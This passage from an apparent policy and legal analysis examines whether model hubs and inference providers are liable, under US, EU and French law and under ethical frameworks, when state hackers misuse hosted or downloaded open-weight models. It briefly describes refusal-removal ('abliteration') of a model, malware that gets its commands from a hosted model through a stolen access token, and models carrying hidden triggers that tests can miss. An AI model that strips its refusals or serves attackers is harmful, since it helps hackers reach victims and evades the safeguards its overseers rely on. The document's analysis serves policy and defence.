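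When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, it also let foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations use the model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the government had reversed the ban on Fable as well by 1 July. It also notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the first letter and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware. Zhipu had presumably trained GLM-5.2 long before, but the ban gave it a strong selling point.

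BIS could send a similar letter to a hub or an inference provider. Hugging Face knows even less about its free users than Anthropic does about its paying customers, so it too would probably have to shut off the service for everyone. If the model's weights were public, foreign users could move to a provider abroad the same day.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

BIS had long held that using software on somebody else's server is not an export. It said in 2009 that renting out computing power falls outside its rules, and a 2014 opinion dealt with online shops whose customers use programs in the cloud without downloading them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, there was no export as long as foreign users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.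 Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the Export Implications of Cloud Computing* notes that cloud companies remain bound by sanctions even where the export rules do not apply.

The letter to Anthropic relied on a wider reading. Under the rules, "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt is a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough, because a release has to reveal the technology itself. A user who receives an answer does not see the weights or the source code.

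People can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the compiled program that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This comparison, from Harvard Law Review, is a good reply to an argument Commerce might make, that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for Commerce. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such an item could therefore itself be controlled technology, and the user obviously receives the answer. But this argument would justify restricting particular answers, and Harvard Law Review observes that the letter named whole models without identifying any controlled item that their answers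 would help to build.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence agencies, such as Russia's GRU, in a limited set of countries. That is a strange basis for a restriction that applied to nearly every foreigner in the world, including a Canadian hospital. The government has the stronger case on policy, since an attacker who can use a model remotely may not need to possess it, but that is a reason for Congress to change the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law did not go that far. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

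Commerce's theory about release is even weaker for models with public weights. Anyone can already download Qwen2.5-Coder, so letting a foreigner query it reveals nothing secret about the model. Rozenshtein's argument about answers would still apply, because a public model can produce an exploit that nobody has published. A provider that accepted that argument would have to screen the model's answers rather than check users' nationalities.

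### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or elsewhere. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, closed part of this gap. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to organisations based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran.

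If a data centre abroad starts serving such customers after delivery, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres with customers in these countries must also identify the end users.

The rule regulates chips and computing power, and its main provisions do not mention prompts or answers. But BIS says it wants to prevent the use of this computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The rule clearly covers a Chinese company that rents a thousand chips to run its own model. It is less clear whether a company that buys answers from an inference provider gets "indirect" access to computing power. The wording is broad enough to include this, but BIS does not say so explicitly, and Wiley Rein thinks the rule narrows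 the old cloud exemption without overturning it.

Even on the broad reading, the threshold would exclude most spies. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. A chip's score is roughly how many trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840, and reaching the threshold would take about 760 of them.

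12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

A compressed copy of GLM-5.3 fits on eight H100s, about 1% of the threshold, so an intelligence unit could rent a whole server for its hacking agents and stay far below it. BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one, so a large provider with many Chinese customers could reach the threshold, but a single covert customer would add little to the total.

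The rule also depends on location, because it applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A provider whose chips never left the United States therefore seems to be outside it, while Scaleway or Nebius could fall within it if they served enough customers from the listed countries. Hugging Face's routing makes compliance awkward for such providers, because they have to know who is using their chips but the customer's account is with Hugging Face.

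### One agency, three kinds of access

Suppose GRU Unit 26165, under its own name, asks an American hub for the same open-weight model as a public download, as a gated download, and through a hosted endpoint. The table gives a reading of how current US law applies to each.

| What the unit does | Sanctions | Export controls | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads a public file | The exemption for informational materials probably covers the file, but not extra services such as technical help | Published weights are outside the ordinary licensing rules | Whether weights are informational materials |
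| Applies at a gate | The hub or an American uploader should refuse a known listed applicant | An automatic gate probably leaves the file published; selective approval may mean that a licence is necessary | Whether the hub or the uploader is the exporter |
| Calls a hosted endpoint | The hub may not serve it without a licence | Knowingly running the model would be support for military intelligence | Whether each answer is also an export |

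The argument over exports hardly matters for the endpoint, because sanctions and the support rule already forbid the service. It matters much more for foreigners who are not on any list, including nearly everyone who lost access because of the letter to Anthropic.

When a hub gates access to a model, the exemption might protect the file itself. But manually approving a request from the GRU would be a decision to help it, and no sensible company would want to test the exemption that way. An automatic gate approves requests without anyone making that decision or checking usernames against a sanctions list. If the GRU used its own name, the hub would have a record of accepting a listed agency, which could be worse for the hub than an anonymous download.

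Sanctions screening software compares customers' names and addresses with the government's lists, but state operators don't use their own names. The software also makes mistakes when customers are honest. Microsoft's system missed some listed customers in Russia and China because they had entered their names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. Amazon, which settled a smaller case in 2020, failed to stop orders to an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because its software did not recognise the spelling.

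In the LAMEHUG case, screening would have checked the token owners' usernames against a list that probably did not include them, and the network addresses would have pointed to Ukraine. The hub and its provider may still have been liable for serving the GRU without a licence, since strict liability does not require knowledge. OFAC would be unlikely to punish a company that attackers had deceived this way, but it might be less lenient if the tokens kept working after CERT-UA's report.

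Identity checks can fail even when they are more thorough than those a hub would run on its users. In 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean programmer who had used a stolen American identity to pass a background check and four video interviews.

Screening works better after an investigation. OFAC's entries for hackers sometimes include email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets, and a hub can search its existing accounts for these whenever the list changes, but only if it still has the records. Since March 2025, OFAC has required companies to keep records of transactions covered by its rules for ten years. This requirement probably does not cover every free request from an unknown user, but a hub that deletes its logs after 30 days will have trouble showing which requests came from a listed agency.

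## Can a hub be held liable for a state actor's use of a model?

Victims of a hack cannot sue a hub for breaking US sanctions, because only the government can enforce them. They would have to rely on other laws, and in the United States they would probably lose if the hub only stored a model that the hackers used. They would have a better case, though still a hard one, if the hub kept running a model for an account after someone warned it about that account. In the European Union, a hub that ignores a clear warning about illegal material can lose its main legal protection.

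A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A national cyber agency tells an American hub with an office in Paris that a named account serves a state hacking group. The agency attaches a copy of the group's malware, which contains the account's access token. The account has uploaded a modified model that anyone can download. The malware gets its commands from a different model through the hub's hosted inference service. The hub does nothing for a month, and in that time the malware steals documents from a French engineering company.

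### Section 230 and the model's answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main legal protection for American websites that carry other people's material. It bars courts from treating a site as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have mostly held that a site keeps this protection even after it learns that the material is harmful. A weights file uploaded by a user seems to count as information provided by someone else, although no appeals court appears to have ruled on this.

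The protection does not apply to federal criminal prosecutions. Victims cannot use that exception for their own lawsuits, as a federal appeals court held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about attacks by Hamas.

Sites are also responsible for their own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court let the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed car crash sue the maker of Snapchat over a feature that displayed the user's speed. Their complaint was about the app's design, not anything a user had posted. A victim might similarly sue over the design of a hub's routing service if, after one provider blocked a request, the service automatically sent it to another.

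It is unclear whether a model's answer counts as somebody else's information. Section 230 does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the material. A hub could argue that the user wrote the prompt, another company trained the model, and the hub only supplied the computers. But the answer did not exist until the hub's server produced it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection. The Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) noted.

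The argument against protecting a hub from liability seems stronger when the hub runs the model itself than when it only routes requests to another company that generates the answer. In the LAMEHUG case, Hugging Face could have argued that it was passing on text generated by Hyperbolic's servers, a defence Hyperbolic would not have had.

A victim could also argue that running a model is not publishing. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), an appeals court held that a city could bar rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes, because processing a booking is different from publishing the advertisement. Running a model to answer requests from malware looks more like processing a booking than publishing an advertisement.

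### Negligence and aiding a crime

A victim who gets past Section 230 and sues for negligence still has to prove that the hub owed a duty of care and that breaching it caused the harm. American courts seldom hold a business responsible for a crime that one stranger commits against another. A specific warning to the hub helps the victim's case because it makes the harm foreseeable. The closest established rule is negligent entrustment, which can make people liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. A court would have to extend that rule from physical objects to an online service.

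The victim could instead accuse the hub of aiding and abetting the hackers. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, relatives of one of those killed sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law for letting the group use their sites. The companies knew the group had accounts, but they treated it like any other user and had no known connection with the attack.

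The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It was reluctant to punish "mere passive nonfeasance" (a failure to act) and wanted "a strong showing of assistance and scienter" (guilty knowledge), according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. It also found that communication services have no general duty to cut off customers they discover are breaking the law. The weaker the link between a company's help and a particular attack, the more deliberate that help must be for the company to be liable.

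The Court said that a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. Federal officials had warned the wholesaler that convicted doctors were using it as a source, and the Court upheld its conviction for conspiracy. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also called the 2023 decisions "narrow in important respects" in a concurring opinion, which the law firm Akerman reproduced.

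A hub that knows about a specific operation would therefore be in a different position from Twitter. In the invented case, the hub knows which account is involved, who is behind it and how the malware works. The link to the theft is also much closer, since the hub's servers supply commands that the malware runs. But the hub has treated the hackers like any other user. It would face a much greater risk of liability if, after the warning, an employee had raised the account's request limit to keep a valuable customer.

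Two later decisions favour the hub. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. Mexico had not shown that the makers wanted any particular sale to happen, and indifference to the sales was not enough to make them liable.

In the other case, record labels sued Cox, an internet provider that had received more than 163,000 notices of music piracy by its customers. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts that the labels accused Cox of knowingly keeping repeat offenders online to collect their subscription fees, and that a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable only if it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it, according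 to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

If courts applied that rule to hacking, a hub could ignore any number of warnings about customers of an ordinary coding model without becoming liable. A company that advertised hosted models to criminals could still be liable for offering a tailored service. But *Cox* is about copyright, and it may not protect hubs so fully. In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, the losing side called the ruling narrow because Cox did not itself host or distribute the music. Hubs do host and distribute models.

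Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep other routes to liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). One was aiding and abetting, but she thought Cox did not know enough about particular infringers to be liable on that basis, according to Caselaw Logger's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A hub that has received a named account and a sample of the malware knows much more than Cox did.

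Criminal prosecutors do not have to overcome Section 230. But to convict a hub of aiding computer crime, they would have to prove that it meant to help, and a month of silence is weak evidence of that. Their task is easier if the hackers belong to an organisation on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, which includes Iran's Revolutionary Guards but not Russia's GRU. Knowingly providing almost any service to a listed organisation is a crime, even if the provider has no wish to support terrorism. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied this offence to people who wanted to teach listed groups peaceful ways of settling disputes.

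### The European Union's rules

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for material that users store with it, but on stricter terms than Section 230. The host is protected only if it does not actually know about illegal activity or content. Once it knows, it must remove the material or block access "expeditiously" to stay protected. In a claim for damages, it can also lose protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious.

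A host that loses this protection is liable only if national law makes it so. French law is more favourable to victims than American law because its Civil Code makes people liable for harm they cause through carelessness, without requiring victims to prove they were owed a special duty. Victims must still prove fault and causation.

Hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report legally gives the host knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Someone who reports a repository therefore has to say exactly where it is and why it is illegal. They do not have to prove which government was responsible, because breaking into a company's computers is illegal whoever does it. A reliable report that an army uses a model does not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

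A host that removes a model or closes an account must tell the user why, including the facts and the rule it applied, and how to appeal. It normally does not have to reveal who complained, which protects security firms and cyber agencies. Because model hubs show users' material to the public, their users have at least six months to challenge the decision through an internal complaints system. GitHub's unexplained ban of the researcher who published Windows exploits would be hard to reconcile with these requirements if the researcher was in the EU.

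The DSA also requires every host to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This would probably include evidence that hackers are preparing to shut down a hospital, but the hub in the invented case probably would not have to report the theft of engineering documents under this rule.

EU countries cannot require hosts to monitor everything they store or search generally for illegal activity. A hub that investigates voluntarily does not lose its protection from liability for doing so. Courts can order a hub to block particular material. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's highest court allowed orders against identical or nearly identical posts, as long as the host did not have to assess each one for itself. A hub could follow such an order for exact copies of a model by matching their file fingerprints.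 An order that also covered retrained copies would be much harder to justify, because their fingerprints differ.

#### Can a model be illegal content?

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through its connection with an activity. That definition is broad enough to include a weights file, but whether a particular file is illegal depends on other laws, and courts are still working out what such files contain. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found, under British law, that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training photographs.

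The EU's hacking rules are more relevant to state actors. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime, if the distributor intends people to use them that way. France also bans making such programs or data available without a legitimate reason, such as research or computer security. Neither law would cover an ordinary coding model like Qwen. They might cover an abliterated model if its uploader advertised it for breaking into other people's networks, but probably not if they offered it to security testers.

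The DSA's protection for hosts fits hosted inference less well, because it covers information that a user provides and the host stores. A model's answer is new text that the hub's server generates, so a court might decide that the protection doesn't apply to it. National law would then govern the hub's liability, whether or not the hub had received a warning.

#### When the AI Act applies to a hub

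The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who uploads their own model to another company's repository is the provider, and the repository's owner is not. Hugging Face is therefore a provider of the models it develops and publishes itself, but not of Zhipu's or Meta's.

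Someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 chip-hours, far less than a third. Under this test, neither the uploader of an abliterated copy nor the hub probably has a provider's duties for that copy.

A hub that runs a chatbot under its own name is the provider of an AI system under the EU AI Act, even if another company made the underlying model. The hub must then make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, but the Act does not require it to find out whether they work for an intelligence service. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to control state users.

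The EU also has no special law on negligence involving AI, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the French company could not use them.

### Proposals about Chinese models

In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who opposed heavy regulation had blocked the order, along with several other proposals against Chinese models. But support for restrictions was growing again after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a powerful model, Kimi K3.

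Sharma (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* in early September that the administration was reportedly weighing an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By mid-October it had not imposed a general ban, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and there is no public sign that the president has signed a liability order since. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had also held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, although an official panel had approved the move.

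Instead, the government has restricted what its own agencies use. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected the next day, describing the order as covering Chinese companies' AI products and services in general, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

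There is a reasonable case for making hosts liable. A company that earns money from running a model can test it more thoroughly than most of its customers, and liability would give it a reason to do so. Customers may not know where a model came from. The House committees' November report on Chinese models found that Anysphere had built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one of Moonshot's. The public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

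No host can guarantee that a model is safe, since tests can miss a well-hidden trigger. Many hosts would drop Chinese models if they faced unlimited liability. The effect on hubs would depend on whether "hosting" in the order means only running a model or also storing it for download, which Axios did not specify. If storage counts, the order could affect a large part of Hugging Face's activity. The House committees say Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model site.

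The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warning that scaring the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". Ball thought it possible to create enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses, so he was not arguing for a free market in these models. His warning also matters for state misuse, because an obscure provider is less likely to keep useful records or answer a cyber agency's email.

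The House report makes 12 recommendations, including an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of the recommendations listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) or by Bot Mutiny would make hosts liable or require them to check their users. A standard for recording origins would still affect hubs in practice, since a model's page is the obvious place to publish its history.

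Congress is considering similar limits on government purchases. Zhou describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would stop federal agencies buying software built on restricted models, with exceptions that include security research. The Senate's draft defence bill would go further by covering models "substantially derived" from those of ten named Chinese companies. A hub could have trouble labelling such derivatives correctly because uploaders do not always say which model they started from.

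Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded to the threat of restrictions with a joint letter that, according to Sharma, warned against broad limits on open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and is buying Hugging Face, Meta has published many models of its own, and Microsoft owns GitHub. These interests do not make their objections wrong, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposed an outright ban partly because Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company. Sharma adds that a ban on downloads may not be lawful.

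These proposals depend on where a model comes from, and the letter's response also focuses on origin. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation into models' origin, data and training, and into how companies obtain the models. None of the proposals would cover a Russian unit that ran Meta's Llama on an American server, but they could cause an American shop that used Qwen to answer customers' questions to lose its supplier.

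An example in the House report shows why a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for checks on users. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites. Keeping DeepSeek out of American government offices would not have prevented the break-ins. A duty to act on credible warnings about particular accounts might have helped if the attacker was using hosted inference, and it could apply to models from any country. The companies behind the industry letter could support such a duty without accepting limits on open models.

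### The ignored warning under each set of rules

The table shows how these rules and proposals would apply to the hub that did nothing for a month. The US entries are the least certain, because courts have not yet decided a case like this one.

| Rules | The uploaded model | The hosted inference |
|---|---|---|
| US civil law | Section 230 probably defeats the claim | The claim might go ahead, but the victim would struggle to prove a duty or deliberate help |
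| US criminal law | Prosecutors would need proof of intent, unless the group is a listed terrorist organisation | The same, with a greater risk because the hub keeps providing a service. Sanctions penalties may also apply |
| DSA and French law | The hub loses protection if the warning made clear that the model was illegal | The DSA may not protect the hub at all; French law decides whether it was careless |
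| EU AI Act | No duty to act on the warning | No duty to act on the warning |
| Draft US liability order | Relevant only if the model is Chinese and "hosting" includes storage | Relevant only if the model is Chinese; it may not cover attacks on outsiders |
| House recommendations | No known duty for the hub | No known duty for the hub |

The liability order might not help the French company even if the model was Chinese. Axios described liability for a breach of security, which most naturally means a failure that harms the host or its customers. The hub's systems and the model worked as intended, and the hackers used them against someone else.

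Causation would be easier to prove for the hosted model than for the download. The malware carried the account's token, so revoking the token would have stopped that copy from getting commands. The hub could reply that the hackers would soon have sent out a new version with another token. That argument is good for an attack in the fourth week but weak for one on the day after the warning. Removing the uploaded model might have made no difference, because the hackers already had it.

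Liability also depends heavily on the quality of the warning. If the agency had sent only a username and a statement of "moderate confidence", the hub could reasonably have asked for more evidence before closing the account, though it would have had less excuse for doing nothing. Because the hub had the token, it did not need to decide who the hackers were before revoking it.

A hub also takes little legal risk by restricting a model or closing an account. Section 230 protects American sites that restrict material in good faith, and users rarely win lawsuits over closed accounts. In the EU, the hub would have to explain its decision and consider any appeal.

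## What do hubs owe beyond what the law demands?

The hub that ignored a warning for a month might never have to pay anything under American law, but most people would still think it had done something wrong. The possible reasons for holding a company responsible for its customers' actions don't all apply equally to a hub.

### Five grounds of responsibility

The first ground for such a duty is knowledge. Before the warning, the hub was like a landlord who does not know that a tenant is a burglar. Afterwards, it had the account's name and a sample of the malware. But ignorance is a poor excuse if a company has arranged not to know, for instance by having nobody read its abuse reports.

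A hub's duties depend on how much control it has, because it cannot owe what it is unable to do. It can stop a hosted model at once, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible. This excuses the hub for what happens after a download, but also gives it reason to take more care beforehand.

A company's contribution is how much its service added to the harm. LAMEHUG ran commands that came from a hosted model, so the service was part of the attack. The attackers could have found another model, which reduces the difference the service made. That does not fully excuse the company, just as a getaway driver is not excused because the robbers would have found someone else.

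Profit is a weaker reason to hold a hub responsible here. APT28 probably used stolen or free access, so hardly anyone made money from it. A company that profits from a service overall can reasonably be expected to pay for an abuse team, but that doesn't mean it is to blame for a particular attack.

The last ground is the burden of acting. Revoking a token takes minutes and the owner can create another, so a hub needs a very good reason not to revoke one. Investigating 18 million users would take a great deal of work and mostly affect innocent people.

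### The UN Guiding Principles

The best-known international standard on this question is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should respect human rights even where national law requires less.

According to a guide from the United Nations human rights office, a company can be involved in a harm in three ways. It causes the harm if its own activities produce it, as when a factory pollutes a town's drinking water. It contributes if it helps somebody else do the harm. The guide's example is an internet company that gives a government user data, which the government then uses to prosecute dissidents. A company is merely linked to a harm if a business partner is responsible and the company's product or service is involved, for example if a bank lends money to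 a firm that evicts people in breach of agreed standards.

A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop and help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm through a partner does not have to repair anything, but should use whatever influence it has over that partner.

OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from a UN project on technology companies, says that a company may be causing or contributing to a harm when a third party uses its product to inflict it. On this reading, a hub that unknowingly runs a model for spies is probably only linked to the harm they do with it, but the hub is contributing to that harm if it continues after a credible warning.

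The categories fit some cases badly. Someone who downloads a public file without an account hardly has a business relationship with the hub. If spies use a stolen token, the hub's relationship is with the token's owner.

In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, the legal scholar Stepan Wood argues that a company's influence over others can itself create a responsibility if there is a morally significant connection between them. John Ruggie, who drafted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, had rejected influence as a basis for responsibility. A hub whose servers are answering requests from malware has such a connection, whoever owns the access token, and it can help the victims with little effort by passing on their network addresses.

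The principles also protect people rather than governments. Stealing a ministry's purchasing plans may violate nobody's human rights, but informants could be killed if a list of their names is stolen. Under the guide, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. By that standard, a model that helps an army choose targets for air strikes deserves more attention than LAMEHUG, although most of the public argument about hubs concerns hacking.

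### The hub as a neutral library

Gorwa and Veale recount that when Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, an anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes this argument more fully in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm mainly because of how people use it, and would rather promote responsible use than try to make the tool safe. By this reasoning, a hub might act like a public library, which stocks whatever is lawful and does not ask readers why they want it.

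The best reason for neutrality is that hubs will come under pressure over the judgements they make. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made synthetic recordings of Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the underlying software's licence, which banned political activities. Many countries would protect such a recording as satire. Hugging Face later said that a rightsholder had asked for the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind the request. A hub with a firm rule against removing lawful material could have refused. Neutrality also keeps capable models available to defenders, including Hugging Face's own security team in July 2026.

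However, a hub that runs a model does more than a library that lends a chemistry book, because it does something close to mixing the chemicals for the reader. Supporters of neutrality can sensibly answer by limiting it to stored files, but hosted inference then needs a different rule.

Hardly anyone defends complete neutrality. Ng wants models to refuse requests for help with clearly criminal acts. Hugging Face argued in its 2024 comments that models designed for harm are best compared to malware. Its chief executive, Delangue, has said he wants to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, according to the German broadcaster DW. He presumably meant neutral between companies, since Hugging Face does remove models.

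### Acting only on specific abuse

Since 2021, GitHub's policy has roughly been to act when somebody uses its service in an attack, rather than guess what people intend. A hub can apply such a rule without deciding whether it is dealing with a Russian agency or a teenager. The rule also doesn't restrict defenders' tools.

Hugging Face's 2024 comments partly support this approach. The company urged the US government to "target use cases", but explained that hubs write rules about models rather than uses. A rule about models would not have covered LAMEHUG, because there was nothing wrong with Qwen, the model it used. A hub that wants to act on abuse therefore needs rules for its hosted service as well as its files.

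The hub acts too late to help an attack's first victims, and critics can fairly object to that. Acting earlier would require monitoring everyone, which mostly catches people who aren't attackers.

A more serious problem is that a hub could avoid all its duties by never finding anything out. It should therefore be judged by what a careful company would have known. If a cyber agency sends a warning to the hub's published address and nobody opens it, the hub should be treated as if it had read the warning. This solves the problem, but the hub must then also pay for people to receive and check reports.

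### The hub as gatekeeper

Others want hubs to decide in advance which models are too dangerous to offer. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of AI-generated sexual videos, argues that developers are responsible for creating harmful models but that distribution platforms are "principally responsible for their accessibility". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that offering unrestricted models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, warned that anyone can now get frontier capability "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, but he is right that anyone can download a public model, whatever their intent.

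The argument for gatekeeping is that nobody can recall a released model, so only a decision made before release can be fully effective. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would keep most models open but let only credentialed researchers download those that exceed defined danger thresholds and have clear scientific value. It cites the reported military use of Meta's models, which the licence forbade, as evidence that legal terms offer "little practical security" once the weights are public.

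*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that people review the models on OpenMMLab, a curated collection, whereas anyone can upload to Hugging Face, ModelScope or PyTorch Hub. Review is therefore possible for a small collection, but this is little evidence of whether a site with 3 million models could do the same.

Models banned from one hub also appear on other sites. *Monet* (2026) studied image models tailored for harmful services, including those on CivArchive, a site that preserves models from other hubs. About 12% of the harmful models archived there had already been banned from their original platforms. An intelligence agency will search such an archive, even if casual users may never do so.

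Reviewing every upload would also delay developers who post frequent revisions, and it could turn the hub into a publisher. Limiting review to the few most capable models would avoid most of the delay, but one company would still decide who gets the most useful models, and governments would have a strong reason to influence its choices.

Even experts on removing refusals from models disagree. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, calls the refusals "censorship". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

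### Duties that grow with control

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, held a workshop with GitHub in April 2024 on who should do what about open models. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, set out 15 measures and divided them among the companies that make, adapt, host and build on models. Hosting services have sole or shared responsibility for five:

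- moderating the models they store
- receiving reports of incidents
- penalising users who break the rules
- deciding when to withdraw a model
- publishing transparency reports

Under the framework, a host that runs models should do more than one that only offers downloads. It should monitor how people use the models and enforce its terms. Monitoring may be impossible for downloaded models, so for those the host should respond to reports of abuse and make worrying models harder to find. Srikumar and colleagues add that penalties depend on logins, so they work better against people who upload models than against people who download them. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) called the framework "an important step forward".

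This position is appealing because it expects no company to do more than it can. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction between closed models, which a developer can monitor, and open weights. The other grounds of responsibility mostly support the same conclusion. A hub that runs a model can learn more about an attack than one that stores a file, and its service contributes to the attack more directly. Hugging Face both stored Qwen and passed on LAMEHUG's prompts, but only passing on the prompts gave it tokens to revoke.

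A hub should have to justify a design that leaves it unable to help victims, for example because it deletes logs sooner or passes all requests to outside providers. Otherwise, companies could reduce their duties by giving up control. Giving up control is itself a decision, and B-Tech includes product design and licensing among the activities a company should examine.

Duties can also go unmet when it is unclear which company is responsible, as Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge, so a hub and the providers it routes requests to need to agree in advance who does what. Privacy is harder to deal with. The framework says hosts must balance it against monitoring but doesn't explain how. Keeping records of requests but not their text would be a reasonable compromise.

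This position complements acting on specific abuse. Control determines what a hub should be able to do, and the hub should do it when there is evidence of abuse. Neither principle defines abuse. Under the framework, hosts should report severe cases to the authorities, but this helps little if the authorities are responsible for the abuse.

### Whose operations count as misuse?

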